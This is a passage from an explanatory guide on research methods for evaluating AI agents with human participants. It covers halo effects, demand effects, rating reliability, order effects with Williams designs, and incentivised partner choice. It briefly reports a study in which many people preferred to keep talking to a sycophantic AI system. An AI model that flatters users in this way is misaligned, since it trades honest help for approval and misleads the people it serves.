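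### One impression colouring the rest

A halo effect occurs when a person's overall impression of something changes how they judge its separate qualities. In another experiment from 1977, Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two versions of a filmed interview with a teacher, who behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to find his accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find it irritating.

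Halo effects can make a detailed questionnaire look more informative than it is. If the woman likes Red, she may give it high marks for teamwork, predictability and skill without thinking about each one, and the researcher will count one opinion three times. The marks will also agree closely, which raises Cronbach's alpha and makes the scale look more reliable.

Closely correlated ratings of different qualities can be a sign of a halo effect, but they don't prove one. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated responses from 21 language models. They averaged people's opinions of each model on seven qualities, including safety, creativity and factual accuracy. Across the models, the averages for different qualities had a mean correlation of 0.92. A halo effect could produce this correlation, but so could real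 differences between the models, since a better model may well be better at most things.

One way to tell the difference is to ask about something the agents share. If Red and Blue use the same card images and people rate Red's images as clearer, the gap must come from something other than the images. Researchers can also write items for this purpose. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a study in which eight people judged how similar pairs of AI responses were in meaning and in form. Its designers added items to the 90 main pairs to check for halo effects, consistency and attention.

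A researcher can reduce the effect by having people rate both agents on one quality before moving to the next. Questions about events also help. "How often did Red play a card you had warned it about?" leaves less room for a general impression than "How attentive was Red?", and the researcher can check the answer against a record of the game.

### Answers meant to please

A participant may know exactly what she thinks of an agent and still give a different answer on a questionnaire. One reason is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. It may lead someone who enjoys an agent's flattery to report that they value honest criticism. Another is experimenter demand, the tendency to give the answer one thinks the researcher wants. For example, a participant might praise an agent because the researcher seemed proud of it.

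Both tendencies can raise average ratings, but good agents also get high ratings, so a clearer sign is that answers change with who is asking or how anonymous the form is. Researchers can reduce the errors by collecting answers anonymously, wording questions neutrally, and hiding which agent is new or which one they built. Kirk and colleagues labelled their models "Model A" and so on, and reassigned the labels for each set of conversations. It also helps if the person running the session does not know which agent the team hopes will win, or if participants lose something by answering untruthfully.

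A researcher can estimate how much demand affects ratings by telling participants which agent the team expects people to prefer. A randomly chosen half are told Red, and the other half are told Blue. If the two groups give nearly the same ratings, an accidental hint about the team's expectations is unlikely to explain the main study's result.

People might even be polite to the machine itself. Clifford Nass and colleagues first published evidence for this in 1994 and a fuller account in 1999. In their experiment, a computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Some students rated the computer on the same machine, and others rated it on an identical machine in the next room. With 10 students in each group, the average score was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. The students seemed to be polite to the computer they were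 rating, much as people are kinder about a teacher when the teacher asks for their opinion.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, used the original script to repeat the procedure with 132 people but did not replicate the result. The average was 5.7 in both groups. The original difference was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological experiment. Heyselaar's data are hard to reconcile with a politeness effect larger than about a third of a standard deviation.

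Heyselaar suggests that the failure occurred because people treat a machine socially only while it is new to them. Related studies fit this idea loosely. They found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but none to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that today's participants assume all computers share data, and so were polite on both machines. The ratings cannot rule this out, since both groups' were about as high as those from the students who had answered on the computer they were rating.

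Neither experiment involved a modern chatbot, which can sound much more human than a desktop computer from the 1990s. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* assumes that people respond socially to such systems, but it does not test whether politeness affects ratings. If the chatbot itself asks "Was I helpful?", politeness may affect the answer. Developers can easily avoid this risk by putting the rating form on a separate page that is not written in the chatbot's voice.

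### General priorities and specific requests

The way a researcher frames a question can also produce misleading answers. People can describe what they want from AI in general or judge a particular response. Participants in PRISM did both in late 2023. They first rated how important it was to them that an AI system be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then held about six conversations each. In each one, up to four models replied to the participant's opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

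Chen and colleagues compared the general priorities of 1,396 participants with their ratings of 29,347 replies. If people rate replies according to their priorities, those who put factual accuracy first should give factual replies higher ratings than other people do.

Whether people's priorities matched their ratings depended on how Chen and colleagues measured accuracy and the other qualities. They first used measures that a program could calculate from the text, such as counting numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative". With these measures, they found no reliable relation between priorities and ratings. They then measured the same qualities by what other participants thought of the model that wrote the reply. This time, people who gave a quality more priority gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it.

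The difference was clear, though the effect was modest. When the researchers measured a quality by other people's opinions, one standard deviation more of it was worth about 0.9 extra rating points out of 100 to someone whose priority for that quality was one standard deviation higher. With the text measures, the figure was about 0.1. People may rate good models highly on every quality, so Chen and colleagues also paired each priority with other people's opinions of a different quality. The relation disappeared, so general approval of the best models is unlikely to explain the result.

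The failure of the text measures is weak evidence that people do not know what they want, because a false statement can contain as many numbers as a true one, and the counts had almost no relation to how factual participants found the replies. Other people's opinions may have succeeded partly because Chen and colleagues averaged them over many people and conversations for each model, which leaves less random error than in a measure of a single reply.

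Participants' specific requests revealed preferences about reply length, which the list of priorities had left out. Yet length had the strongest relation to ratings of any feature the researchers measured, and replies one standard deviation longer received about 5.6 more points. Some participants brought up length themselves when they commented on a conversation. Those who had asked for shorter replies gave less credit for length in later conversations, and those who had asked for longer replies gave more. Participants' rankings of the listed qualities did not help predict these differences.

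This finding about length is promising, but it came from an analysis that Chen and colleagues added after writing their plan, and their program missed roughly four fifths of the requests that a human reader would have found. The requests also did little to predict individual judgements. A statistical model that ignored who was rating put 65.8% of pairs of replies in the right order. Adding people's comments from other conversations raised this by only 0.13 percentage points, and adding their general priorities did not raise it at all.

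The ratings that Chen and colleagues call revealed preferences are marks on a scale, just as the priorities are. Their only consequence, a small one, was that participants went on talking to the model they rated highest. The comparison is therefore between general and specific self-reports, and it cannot settle whether people act on what they say.

Participants' reasons for preferring a reply also matched their perceptions of it more closely than they matched features of its text. People who said they picked a reply because it was factual usually perceived it as factual, and the correlation-like measure linking reasons to perceptions was 0.55. The measures linking reasons to text features were all below 0.05. The woman who said she chose Blue for its teamwork may likewise have described her impression honestly, but her answer may still be weak evidence of which of Blue's moves created that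 impression.

### Asking the same question again

If a rating reflects a settled preference, the person should give a similar answer when asked again under the same conditions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of this. People compared two AI replies to one of their own queries, one written with access to their personal information and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

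A simple calculation shows what this means for a single answer. Ignore ties, and suppose that each answer matches the person's settled preference with probability *q*, independently of their other answers. Two answers agree if both match the preference or neither does:

chance of agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

Agreement of 68% corresponds to *q* = 0.8, so one answer would match the settled preference four times out of five. The majority of three answers would match it about 90% of the time, so repeating a question can reduce random error considerably.

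Strong preferences seemed steadier. When participants first marked one reply as much better, they preferred it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they marked it as slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, chance could explain that gap. The kidney study provides better evidence, because Keswani and colleagues repeated six comparisons twice in every session for 404 people, who each completed at least three sessions. People departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the choice was hard.

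These percentages measure how often people departed from their usual answer, so they can't be compared directly with the 32% of AI comparisons in which people did not prefer the same reply again. By the formula above, someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give two different answers to a repeated question 32% of the time. The hardest kidney decisions were therefore about as unstable as the AI comparisons. Some of this instability may have been a real change of mind. Many of the more consistent participants came to rely more heavily on the fact that mattered most to them, which could reflect tiredness or a clearer view of what they wanted.

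Ratings on a scale can vary even more. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the PRISM dataset for cases where one person had rated nearly identical material more than once. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant saw the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that the participant had no real preference about such a bland exchange.

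That is plausible, but participants in PRISM also rated several replies side by side. A person could therefore rate a plain greeting 100 beside poor replies and 50 beside better ones without changing their standards. The "Hello" case is also extreme, and Ghafouri and colleagues found it among cases they had selected for being inconsistent.

Dropping inconsistent people from a study can change the result. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. Part of this gap may exist because someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent. Reporting the result both with and without the inconsistent people is safer.

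Repeating a questionnaire is a much harder test when it is blind, meaning that people answer again without seeing what they said before. Kirk and colleagues instead showed participants from PRISM what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is weaker evidence than a blind repeat would give, because people may accept the answers they are shown. Wu's annotators readily accepted choices they had never made. Almost half of Kirk and colleagues' participants also edited their text when they could, though mostly in small ways.

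Even within one sitting, the format of a question can change the answer. Kirk and colleagues asked people to rate and rank four models after the same conversations. The highest-rated model was also ranked first 69% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. In a study that asks for a single favourite, some people would therefore probably choose a different model if the question were asked in another format.

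People can answer a question consistently without their answers being valid. The reasons that PRISM participants gave were fairly consistent across conversations, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.76, but had little to do with the measured text. People can also understand the same word differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may give the same answers every week, but their average will still mix answers to two different questions. Researchers can catch this by asking a few people, before the main study, to explain in their own words what each item means.

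### The most trustworthy questions

Answers deserve the most confidence when the question is specific, concerns a recent experience and asks for a comparison. "Which bot gave you more useful hints in the games you have just played?" is better in all three ways than "How important is it to you that an AI partner communicates well?" Respondents have less to remember and interpret, and they don't need a theory of their own tastes.

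The evidence for asking specific questions is encouraging but limited, since it comes mostly from the requests about length in PRISM. Researchers also have to know what to ask about, which they can learn by asking a few open questions first. The case for asking about recent events is based on what psychologists know about memory, and it is strongest when a developer wants to know how people found each part of the experience.

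Comparison helps because people use rating scales differently. If the woman generously adds a point to every mark, the extra point disappears when a researcher subtracts her mark for Blue from her mark for Red. But comparative questions are not always more sensitive than ratings. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the two best models differed by about 1.5 points out of 100 in the ratings, but could not be separated in the rankings.

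Asking people to compare two agents removes only the errors that affect both agents equally. If the researcher has hinted that Red is the favourite, or if everyone meets Blue last, the resulting error remains in full, even in answers to the most specific comparative questions about recent events.

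## The order in which people meet the agents

By the time a participant meets the second agent, Blue, she has played four games of Hanabi with the first, Red. She knows the game better, is a little more tired, and has an idea of how a bot plays, all of which can affect her rating of Blue. If every participant meets the agents in this order, Blue's average rating will include these effects and Red's won't. Researchers can remove part of the problem by counterbalancing, varying the order across participants so that each agent appears equally often in each position.

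### How order changes a rating

Practice usually helps whichever agent comes later. If the woman needs four games to learn when to hint and when to discard, she will score better with Blue and may give Blue the credit. The effect of fatigue is harder to predict. Someone who has spent an hour checking one coding agent's work may only skim the next agent's. They might rate the second agent as more reliable because they missed its mistakes, or as more tiresome because they wanted to stop.

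Position bias is the tendency to favour an option because of where it appears in a sequence or on a screen. It seems to be small when people choose between products. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), position shifted people's choices by 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effect was often far larger when AI models made the choices. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product by 90 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was biased against it by 35. Newer models have replaced both, but developers who use a language model instead of human judges should still vary the order of the options.

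Contrast makes a mediocre agent look good after a bad one and bad after a good one. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) describes a way to test for this. In the first of two sessions, 354 people saw a simulated AI model that was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on their group. In the second, every group saw the same images and a model that was right 60% of the time. Any systematic difference in how the groups judged the second session would therefore have to come from the first. However, the participants believed that the model had been updated between sessions, so they might also have been reacting to a product that seemed to improve or get worse.

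Carry-over is the effect that meeting one agent has on how people judge or use the next. Contrast is one form of it, but expectations can carry over too. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes earlier research that found a "one bad apple" effect, in which people who had seen one algorithm perform poorly became less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. A bad first bot could therefore make Blue look better by contrast, or make it look worse by convincing the woman that all bots are bad.

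Working habits also carry over. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) reports a study of 78 professional annotators who marked faces in videos for blurring. For two to three weeks, one group worked by hand, another corrected the suggestions of a "restrained" AI, which marked only the faces it detected with high confidence, and a third corrected those of a "zealous" AI, which also marked doubtful ones. Then all three groups worked by hand. The restrained-AI group was now slower than both other groups and found a smaller share of the faces than the zealous-AI group. Xu and colleagues suggest that this group had come to accept the restrained AI's incomplete marking as good enough.

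### Balancing the order

Full counterbalancing uses every possible order equally often. Two agents have two possible orders, three have six, four have 24 and five have 120. Most studies compare few enough agents for full counterbalancing to be practical. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) covers 43 user studies of AI tools for generating ideas. Seventeen compared two conditions, six compared three, two compared four, and the rest tested a single condition.

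A researcher can instead draw a random order for each participant. This is fair on average, but small studies often end up unbalanced. If 12 people each meet two agents in an order decided by a coin toss, the chance of an even split is only 23%, and the chance of a split of eight to four or worse is 39%. A safer method is to fix the number of people in each order beforehand and randomise only who gets which order.

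With four or more agents, a Latin square needs far fewer orders than full counterbalancing. The orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put each agent in each position once. But B comes straight after A in three of them and never straight after C or D. If A leaves people frustrated, that frustration will harm B's results more than the other agents'.

Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to avoid this. In a Williams design, every agent appears equally often in each position and also follows every other agent equally often. For four agents, four orders are enough:

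| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Which agent follows which |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABDC | A | B | D | C | A→B, B→D, D→C |
| BCAD | B | C | A | D | B→C, C→A, A→D |
| CDBA | C | D | B | A | C→D, D→B, B→A |
| DACB | D | A | C | B | D→A, A→C, C→B |

The last column contains all 12 possible pairs, once each. Such a design is easy to get wrong. In a forum thread titled *different ranks/levels of William design?*, someone reviewing a trial protocol recalls suggesting ABCD, BADC, CDAB and DCBA as a Williams design. Each agent appears once in each position, but A is never next to C, and B is never next to D. Researchers can avoid such mistakes by using software, such as the function described in R Documentation's *Construction of Williams Designs*.

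An odd number of agents requires twice as many orders as agents, so five agents require ten orders and three require six, which is every possible order of three. *Ptolemy* (2026) reports a comparison of three interfaces for exploring data that used this design, assigning two of its 12 participants to each order. The study also rotated three datasets so that no interface always came with the same data.

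In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared an agent that asks the user to confirm its work at intermediate points with one that asks only at the end. Their 48 participants used both versions on three kinds of task. The researchers ordered the tasks using a Williams design and balanced the order of the two versions separately. The version with intermediate checks was preferred by 39 participants (81%). A general liking for whichever version came last could not have produced this result, because with balanced orders it would have pushed the split towards 50%.

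A Williams design balances only which agent comes immediately before each one. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* gives the usual justification that if carry-over from the previous treatment is negligible, carry-over from earlier ones usually is too. Williams also described larger designs that balance agents met earlier, which need 12 orders for four agents.

Even carry-over from the agent immediately before can bias the averages, because no agent ever follows itself. If A annoys people so much that they rate the next agent 0.8 points lower, B, C and D each lose 0.2 points on average, because each follows A in one order out of four. A loses nothing, so it looks 0.2 points better than it should compared with the others. Williams balanced the pairs so that researchers could estimate this effect, by including the previous agent in the analysis, and then correct for it.

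### A worked example with two agents

With only two agents, the researcher can't separate the effect of the previous agent from the effect of coming second, because everyone who meets B second has just met A. Suppose A and B are equally good, and people rate whichever agent they meet first 5 out of 7 and whichever they meet second 5.6, because they've had practice. If everyone meets A first, A averages 5.0 and B averages 5.6, and the researcher wrongly concludes that B is 0.6 points better. If half the participants meet B first, both agents average 5.3.

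Now suppose B, and only B, loses 0.8 points when it follows A, perhaps because A is so quick that B seems slow. B still gains 0.6 points from practice, so people who meet it second give it 5.0 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 4.8.

| Participants | A's rating | B's rating, practice only | B minus A | B's rating, practice and carry-over | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half who meet A first | 5.0 | 5.6 | +0.6 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
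| Half who meet B first | 5.6 | 5.0 | −0.6 | 5.0 | −0.6 |
| Average | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0 | 4.9 | −0.4 |

B now scores 0.4 points lower than A in the balanced study, although the two are equally good. The first-round ratings are still correct, at 5.0 for each agent, because participants had not yet met a second agent.

Ho and Min (2025) explain why this happens in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*. The first round is equivalent to a study where each person meets only one agent. The usual estimate from both rounds is a weighted average of the differences between the agents in the first and second rounds. In the example, these differences are 0 and −0.8, which average −0.4. Counterbalancing therefore works only if carry-over from A to B equals carry-over from B to A, and researchers usually can't verify this in advance.

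Order can affect the influence of one source more than another. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read an AI summary of a product's reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in one order or the other. The summary influenced their opinions more when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position.

Whether B's loss of 0.8 points is an error depends on what the developer wants to know. If B is about to replace A, current users will meet B after A, and their disappointment will be real. New users won't have A to compare B with. Ho and Min accept that the effect of a sequence can be worth estimating, but they distinguish it from the effect of the treatment itself.

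Counterbalancing removes average position effects, but not the effects of unequal carry-over, experimenter demand or poor memory. For example, a hint that Red is the favourite helps Red in both orders.

### Testing for order effects

A researcher can look for a position effect by comparing average ratings in the first and second rounds, and for unequal carry-over by checking whether the difference between the agents changes from one round to the next, as it did in the example. When people choose between agents, the constant *β*₀ in the regression shows whether they favour the one they met first.

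Mayer and colleagues estimated this term at 1.07 for the fifteen-target games in their model based on ratings. Taken at face value, this means that people who rated two agents equally would choose the first one about 75% of the time. In the model of the same choices based on game statistics, the term was only 0.23, which corresponds to 56%, and the 95% interval just included zero. The estimates may differ because people rated the second agent more highly without choosing it more often. Since the term measures the advantage of coming first after accounting for the other variables in the model, researchers should report what those variables are. Mayer and colleagues counterbalanced the order, so a general advantage for the first agent would not have favoured any particular agent.

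In a small study, a non-significant test for carry-over is weak evidence that there was none. Suppose 40 people rate A and B, 20 in each order, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a correlation of 0.5 between each person's two ratings. The test would detect the 0.8-point carry-over in the example only about 16% of the time, while the false preference for A would be statistically significant about 39% of the time.

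The test for carry-over is weaker than the comparison between agents because it compares people who met A first with different people who met B first, so differences in how generously people rate don't cancel out. The researcher would need about 330 people to detect this carry-over 80% of the time. Ho and Min add that even similar results in both rounds don't rule out bias, since different biases may happen to cancel.

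In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested for order effects in a study of AI help with negotiation. The 243 participants, in 81 groups of three, played three bargaining games in which they traded coloured chips. Each game offered a different assistant, which players were free to ignore. The Advisor suggested a move that the player could change, the Coach commented on the player's own plan, and the Delegate made the move without the player's approval. The researchers randomised the order of the assistants, with 13 to 15 groups in each of the six possible orders.

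Groups achieved an average of 0.556 of the maximum possible gain in their first game, 0.557 in their second and 0.611 in their third. None of the differences was statistically significant (*p* = 0.985 for first against second, 0.068 for second against third, and 0.096 for first against third). Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that counterbalancing dealt with order effects. But with only 81 observations per position, the tests can't rule out a sizeable order effect. The rise from the first game to the third was 0.055, and the reported test implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.12.

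That interval includes effects larger than the study's main finding about gains, which was that groups with access to the Delegate gained 0.084 more than groups without AI (*p* = 0.033, or 0.10 after correction for testing three assistants). The Advisor (0.006) and the Coach (0.026) made no clear difference. Yet when players were asked which assistant they would use if they played again, 44% chose the Advisor, only 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted none.

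The evidence that people preferred the Advisor is stronger than the evidence that this preference reduced their gains. The groups without AI came from an earlier study, and the estimated gain to an individual player from access to the Delegate was small and uncertain (0.028, *p* = 0.067). Players also spent about 11 seconds of each 60-second turn waiting for the AI to respond. This left them less time to consider suggestions from the Advisor and the Coach, so a faster Advisor might have produced larger gains.

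The order check covers only what groups earned, so it can't show whether people favoured the assistant they met first or last. Such a habit would not explain the Advisor's lead, because each assistant came last about equally often. Effects carried over from earlier games might explain part of the lead if they differed between assistants. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that players who met the Delegate first could have learned from it to trade more boldly and kept doing so in later games, and that meeting the Coach first could have changed how much they trusted the AI. They also say the study is too small to test for these effects.

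### Meeting one agent or all of them

Carry-over between agents disappears if each participant meets only one of them, but such a study needs many more people. Suppose the true difference between two agents is 0.5 points, with the same standard deviation and correlation as before. To detect it 80% of the time, a researcher needs about 280 people if each meets one agent, and about 70 if each meets both.

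People who meet only one agent also have to decide what a 5 out of 7 means. Someone used to poor chatbots may give Red a 6, while someone used to better ones may give it a 4. Random assignment spreads these people evenly between the agents, so their differing standards make the result noisier but don't bias it. A real difference between the agents can also disappear if people adjust their standards to the agent they meet. Someone who has met only a slow agent may take its speed as normal and give it a 5, then lower that to a 3 after trying a faster one. The 3 is more informative if users will be able to choose between the two agents, but the 5 may be closer to how they will feel if they only ever have the slow one.

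Giving a rating can itself affect later ratings. Ho and Min discuss a 2021 experiment on whether people changed their views on foreign aid after learning that it made up less than 1% of the US federal budget. In one version, the researchers compared people who had been told this with people who had not. In another, they asked the same people before and after telling them. The estimated effect of the information differed substantially between the two versions. Filling in a form about Red could similarly affect the woman's ratings of Blue.

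After the first part of Xu and colleagues' study, both groups of annotators who had AI help said it made the task easier than working by hand. After doing the same task by hand in the second part, they preferred the manual method in several respects, even though the AI had saved them time. Annotating a video took an average of 1.05 hours by hand, 0.91 with the restrained AI and 0.73 with the zealous AI.

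The shift may show that people judge a method differently when they can compare it with another. But everyone in these two groups used the AI first and worked by hand last, and Xu and colleagues note that people might simply prefer the method they have just used. The annotators also answered different questions in the two surveys, first about the AI they had worked with and later about how the methods compared. They already knew the manual tool from other projects, and they had little reason to value speed because they were paid by the hour.

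If half of each group had worked by hand first, Xu and colleagues could have checked whether people favoured the method they had used most recently. The average across both orders might still have been misleading, because the restrained AI seems to have changed how people later worked by hand, and working by hand may not have had an equal effect on how they later worked with the AI.

As a compromise, researchers can have everyone meet both agents in a balanced order and report the first-round ratings separately. The first-round comparison is free of carry-over but less precise. With 40 people and the figures used above, its margin of error would be about ±0.9 points, compared with ±0.5 for both rounds together. Ho and Min also describe a design that randomises the second round independently of the first, so that some people meet the same agent twice. Researchers can then compare ratings of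 B after A with ratings of B after B. They would probably have to disguise the repeated agent, as Mayer and colleagues did when they brought back the same two bots in new colours so that people would judge them afresh.

A break between agents can also help, depending on what carries over. Irritation with Red may fade overnight, but a habit the woman learned from playing with it will probably remain.

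## Letting people choose an agent when the choice has consequences

The woman can give Red a high rating she doesn't believe in without consequence. If the researcher then asks her to choose a partner for the next game, and she has to play with the bot she names, an insincere answer leaves her with a bot she likes less. Economists call the choice incentivised when her pay also depends on how the game goes. She can then lose money by choosing a bot to please the researcher, though this doesn't rule out experimenter demand.

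AI researchers took the idea of partner choice, the decision to stay with an agent or leave it, from evolutionary biology and behavioural economics. It resembles the decision to keep using a product after trying it, which matters to every developer. The meaning of the choice depends on the alternative, the stakes, when people choose, and whether the researcher carries the choice out.

### The alternative

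A choice shows only that someone preferred one option to the others on offer. If the woman chooses another game with Blue over playing alone, she prefers Blue to no partner, but she might have liked Red more. A developer choosing between two versions needs people to compare them directly. To decide whether a game should have a bot at all, the developer needs to know how many people would rather play without one.

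Offering people a choice between an agent and playing alone is an insensitive way to compare two good agents. Suppose that, in the Bradley-Terry model, Blue's utility is one unit higher than Red's. People choosing directly between them will pick Blue 73% of the time, and a study needs only about 35 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Now suppose each person meets one agent and chooses between it and playing alone. If playing alone is one unit worse than Red, 73% of people will stay with Red and 88% with Blue, and the study needs about 105 people per agent. If playing alone is three units worse than Red, 95% will stay with Red and 98% with Blue, and the study needs about 570 people per agent.

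The alternative to the AI may also explain why studies of emotional support disagree about whom people choose. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose an empathetic reply from a human over one from an AI 57% to 62% of the time across four studies, according to *The AI empathy paradox* on Michael Inzlicht's website. In the two main experiments of *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 70% and 63% of people preferred to talk to an AI. The human in those experiments was a stranger, and people expected a conversation instead of a single reply, which may have made them more afraid of being judged. When the same researchers asked a different group about discussing personal matters with "a human", not specifically a stranger, 82% were willing and only 25% would choose an AI. These people could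 accept or reject each option separately, and many were probably thinking of friends.

An AI can gain users because the alternative has become worse. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) proposes that people who distrust other humans transfer their trust to AI. If so, a rise in the share of people choosing an AI adviser might reflect lower trust in doctors or colleagues more than any change in the adviser.

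Researchers should also consider letting people choose no agent. Without that option, the 21% of players in Zhu and colleagues' negotiation study who wanted no assistant would have been counted as preferring whichever one they minded least.

### The stakes

Paying people for each point they score can show how strongly they prefer an agent. Suppose each point in a game is worth 10 cents, and the woman scores five points more with Red than with Blue. Choosing Blue then costs her about 50 cents a game. If she knows this and still chooses Blue, playing with Blue rather than Red is worth at least that much to her. The researcher can vary the pay per point to find the price at which she switches to Red.

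A choice can also have consequences if one option means waiting longer. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes an experiment in which people accepted a substantial wait for a reply from a human when they could have had one from an AI. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, also concludes that people still prefer human empathy when they have to wait for it.

A drawback that the researcher has overlooked, such as one bot loading more slowly, has the same effect without anyone measuring it. Paying participants for points also changes what their choice measures, because it gives them a reason to pick whichever agent earns them the most. A researcher who wants to know which agent people enjoy could pay a fixed fee and have participants spend ten minutes with the agent they choose.

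### When people choose, and whether they get what they chose

A choice made before people have met the agents measures expectations. After one game it measures a first impression, and after twenty it also reflects whatever people have learned or got used to. The researcher must also decide whether people rate the agents before or after choosing. Rating an agent's friendliness first may prompt people to think about friendliness when they choose, and to pick the agent they have just rated highly. Choosing first may lead them to give ratings that justify the choice. Randomly assigning half the participants to choose first would show how large these effects are.

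Carrying out every choice can be expensive, so researchers often tell people that one of their decisions, drawn at random, will count. Ellis and Huang did this in their experiment on lotteries, drawing one of four sets of 13 decisions and then one decision from that set to determine the bonus. One set was the person's own choices. The other three came from an agent that had seen the person's past choices, an agent that had read the person's written instructions, and whichever of the two agents the person had picked.

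Some decisions are unlikely to matter under this arrangement, though any of them might. A person's choice of agent counted one time in four, and the two agents made the same decision about 75% of the time. Choosing one agent over the other therefore changed which lottery the person played only about 6% of the time, so people had little reason to think hard about the choice.

Some questions ask people to choose an agent but don't make them use the one they pick. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports that 54.6% of people picked the sycophantic system as the one they most wanted to keep talking to, and that the order in which they met the three systems made no clear difference. But it reports no further conversation with the chosen system, so the figure is a stated preference. People might have chosen differently if they had had to spend another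 half hour discussing their problem with the system they picked.

### Partner choice in the Coins game

In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2024) compared people's stated preferences with choices that had consequences for them. They first presented the work in 2022. Their agents were small programs trained to play one game, far simpler than today's language-model agents.

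In the game, called Coins, two players of different colours move around a small room and pick up coins, which appear in either player's colour. A player earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Each player gains by grabbing every coin within reach, but both do better if each takes only their own colour. This makes the game a social dilemma, a situation in which what is best for each person is bad for both together.

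McKee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train some agents to pursue only their own score and others to balance it with the other player's. Agents of each kind then either played as they had learned to or made a random move half the time. The researchers expected an agent's goal to affect how warm it seemed, and the random moves to affect how competent it seemed.

| Agent | How it plays | Expected impression |
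|---|---|---|
| Selfish, steady | Takes coins of both colours efficiently | Cold, competent |
| Selfish, erratic | Takes coins of both colours, with half its moves random | Cold, incompetent |
| Prosocial, steady | Leaves the other player's coins alone | Warm, competent |
| Prosocial, erratic | Tries to do the same, with half its moves random | Warm, incompetent |

Two of the experiments, with 101 and 99 participants, measured stated preferences. Each person played 12 one-minute games, which covered every pairing of the four agents. After each game, they rated on five-point scales how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent was. The researchers averaged the first two ratings into a warmth score and the last two into a competence score. After every second game, participants also marked on a five-point scale which of the last two agents they preferred. They earned money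 for their points, about $7 on average, but their stated preferences had no consequences.

The experiment with 99 people used the same game with two points added to every payoff. A player earned three points for taking any coin, and the other player received two points if the coin matched the taker's colour and none if it didn't. McKee and colleagues made the change because people react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size.

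McKee and colleagues kept these payoffs for the partner-choice experiment, which had 301 new participants. Each person played one game with a randomly assigned agent and rated the agent on the same four qualities. The person then learned that there would be one more game, chose whether to play it with the same agent or alone, and played it that way. Points were again worth money, and the average bonus for the session was $1.25. The researchers gave each person only one agent because fatigue and the order of the agents might otherwise have influenced the choice.

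The higher payoffs also made partner choice a fairer test. Under the original rules, a partner could take points from you but never give you any, so someone who cared only about points would always have chosen to play alone. Under the new rules, a partner that took only coins of its own colour gave you two points for each one.

In all three experiments, people preferred agents they saw as warm. The table gives odds ratios, the factor by which the odds change for each additional point of warmth or competence.

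| Experiment | People | What they decided | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 101 | Which of two agents they preferred, on a scale | 2.23 | 0.78 |
| Higher payoffs | 99 | Which of two agents they preferred, on a scale | 2.63 | 0.81 |
| Partner choice | 301 | Whether to play again with the agent or alone | 2.10 | No significant effect |

Someone with an even chance of staying with an agent has odds of 1. If she finds the agent one point warmer, the odds rise to 2.10, and her chance of staying rises to 2.10 / 3.10, or about 68%. Another point raises the odds to 4.41 and the chance to 82%.

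In all three experiments, warmth and competence ratings together predicted preferences better than the person's score did. The score still predicted partner choice when McKee and colleagues included it in the same model as the ratings. In that model, an increase of one standard deviation in warmth multiplied the odds of staying by 2.27, and the same increase in score multiplied them by 1.47.

The warmth ratings may reflect a halo effect, since someone who enjoyed the game for any reason might both call the agent warm and stay with it. But the researchers randomly assigned people to agents, and people favoured the prosocial agents. The agents' behaviour must therefore have influenced the choices, whether or not it did so by making the agents seem warm.

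### Why competence seemed to put people off

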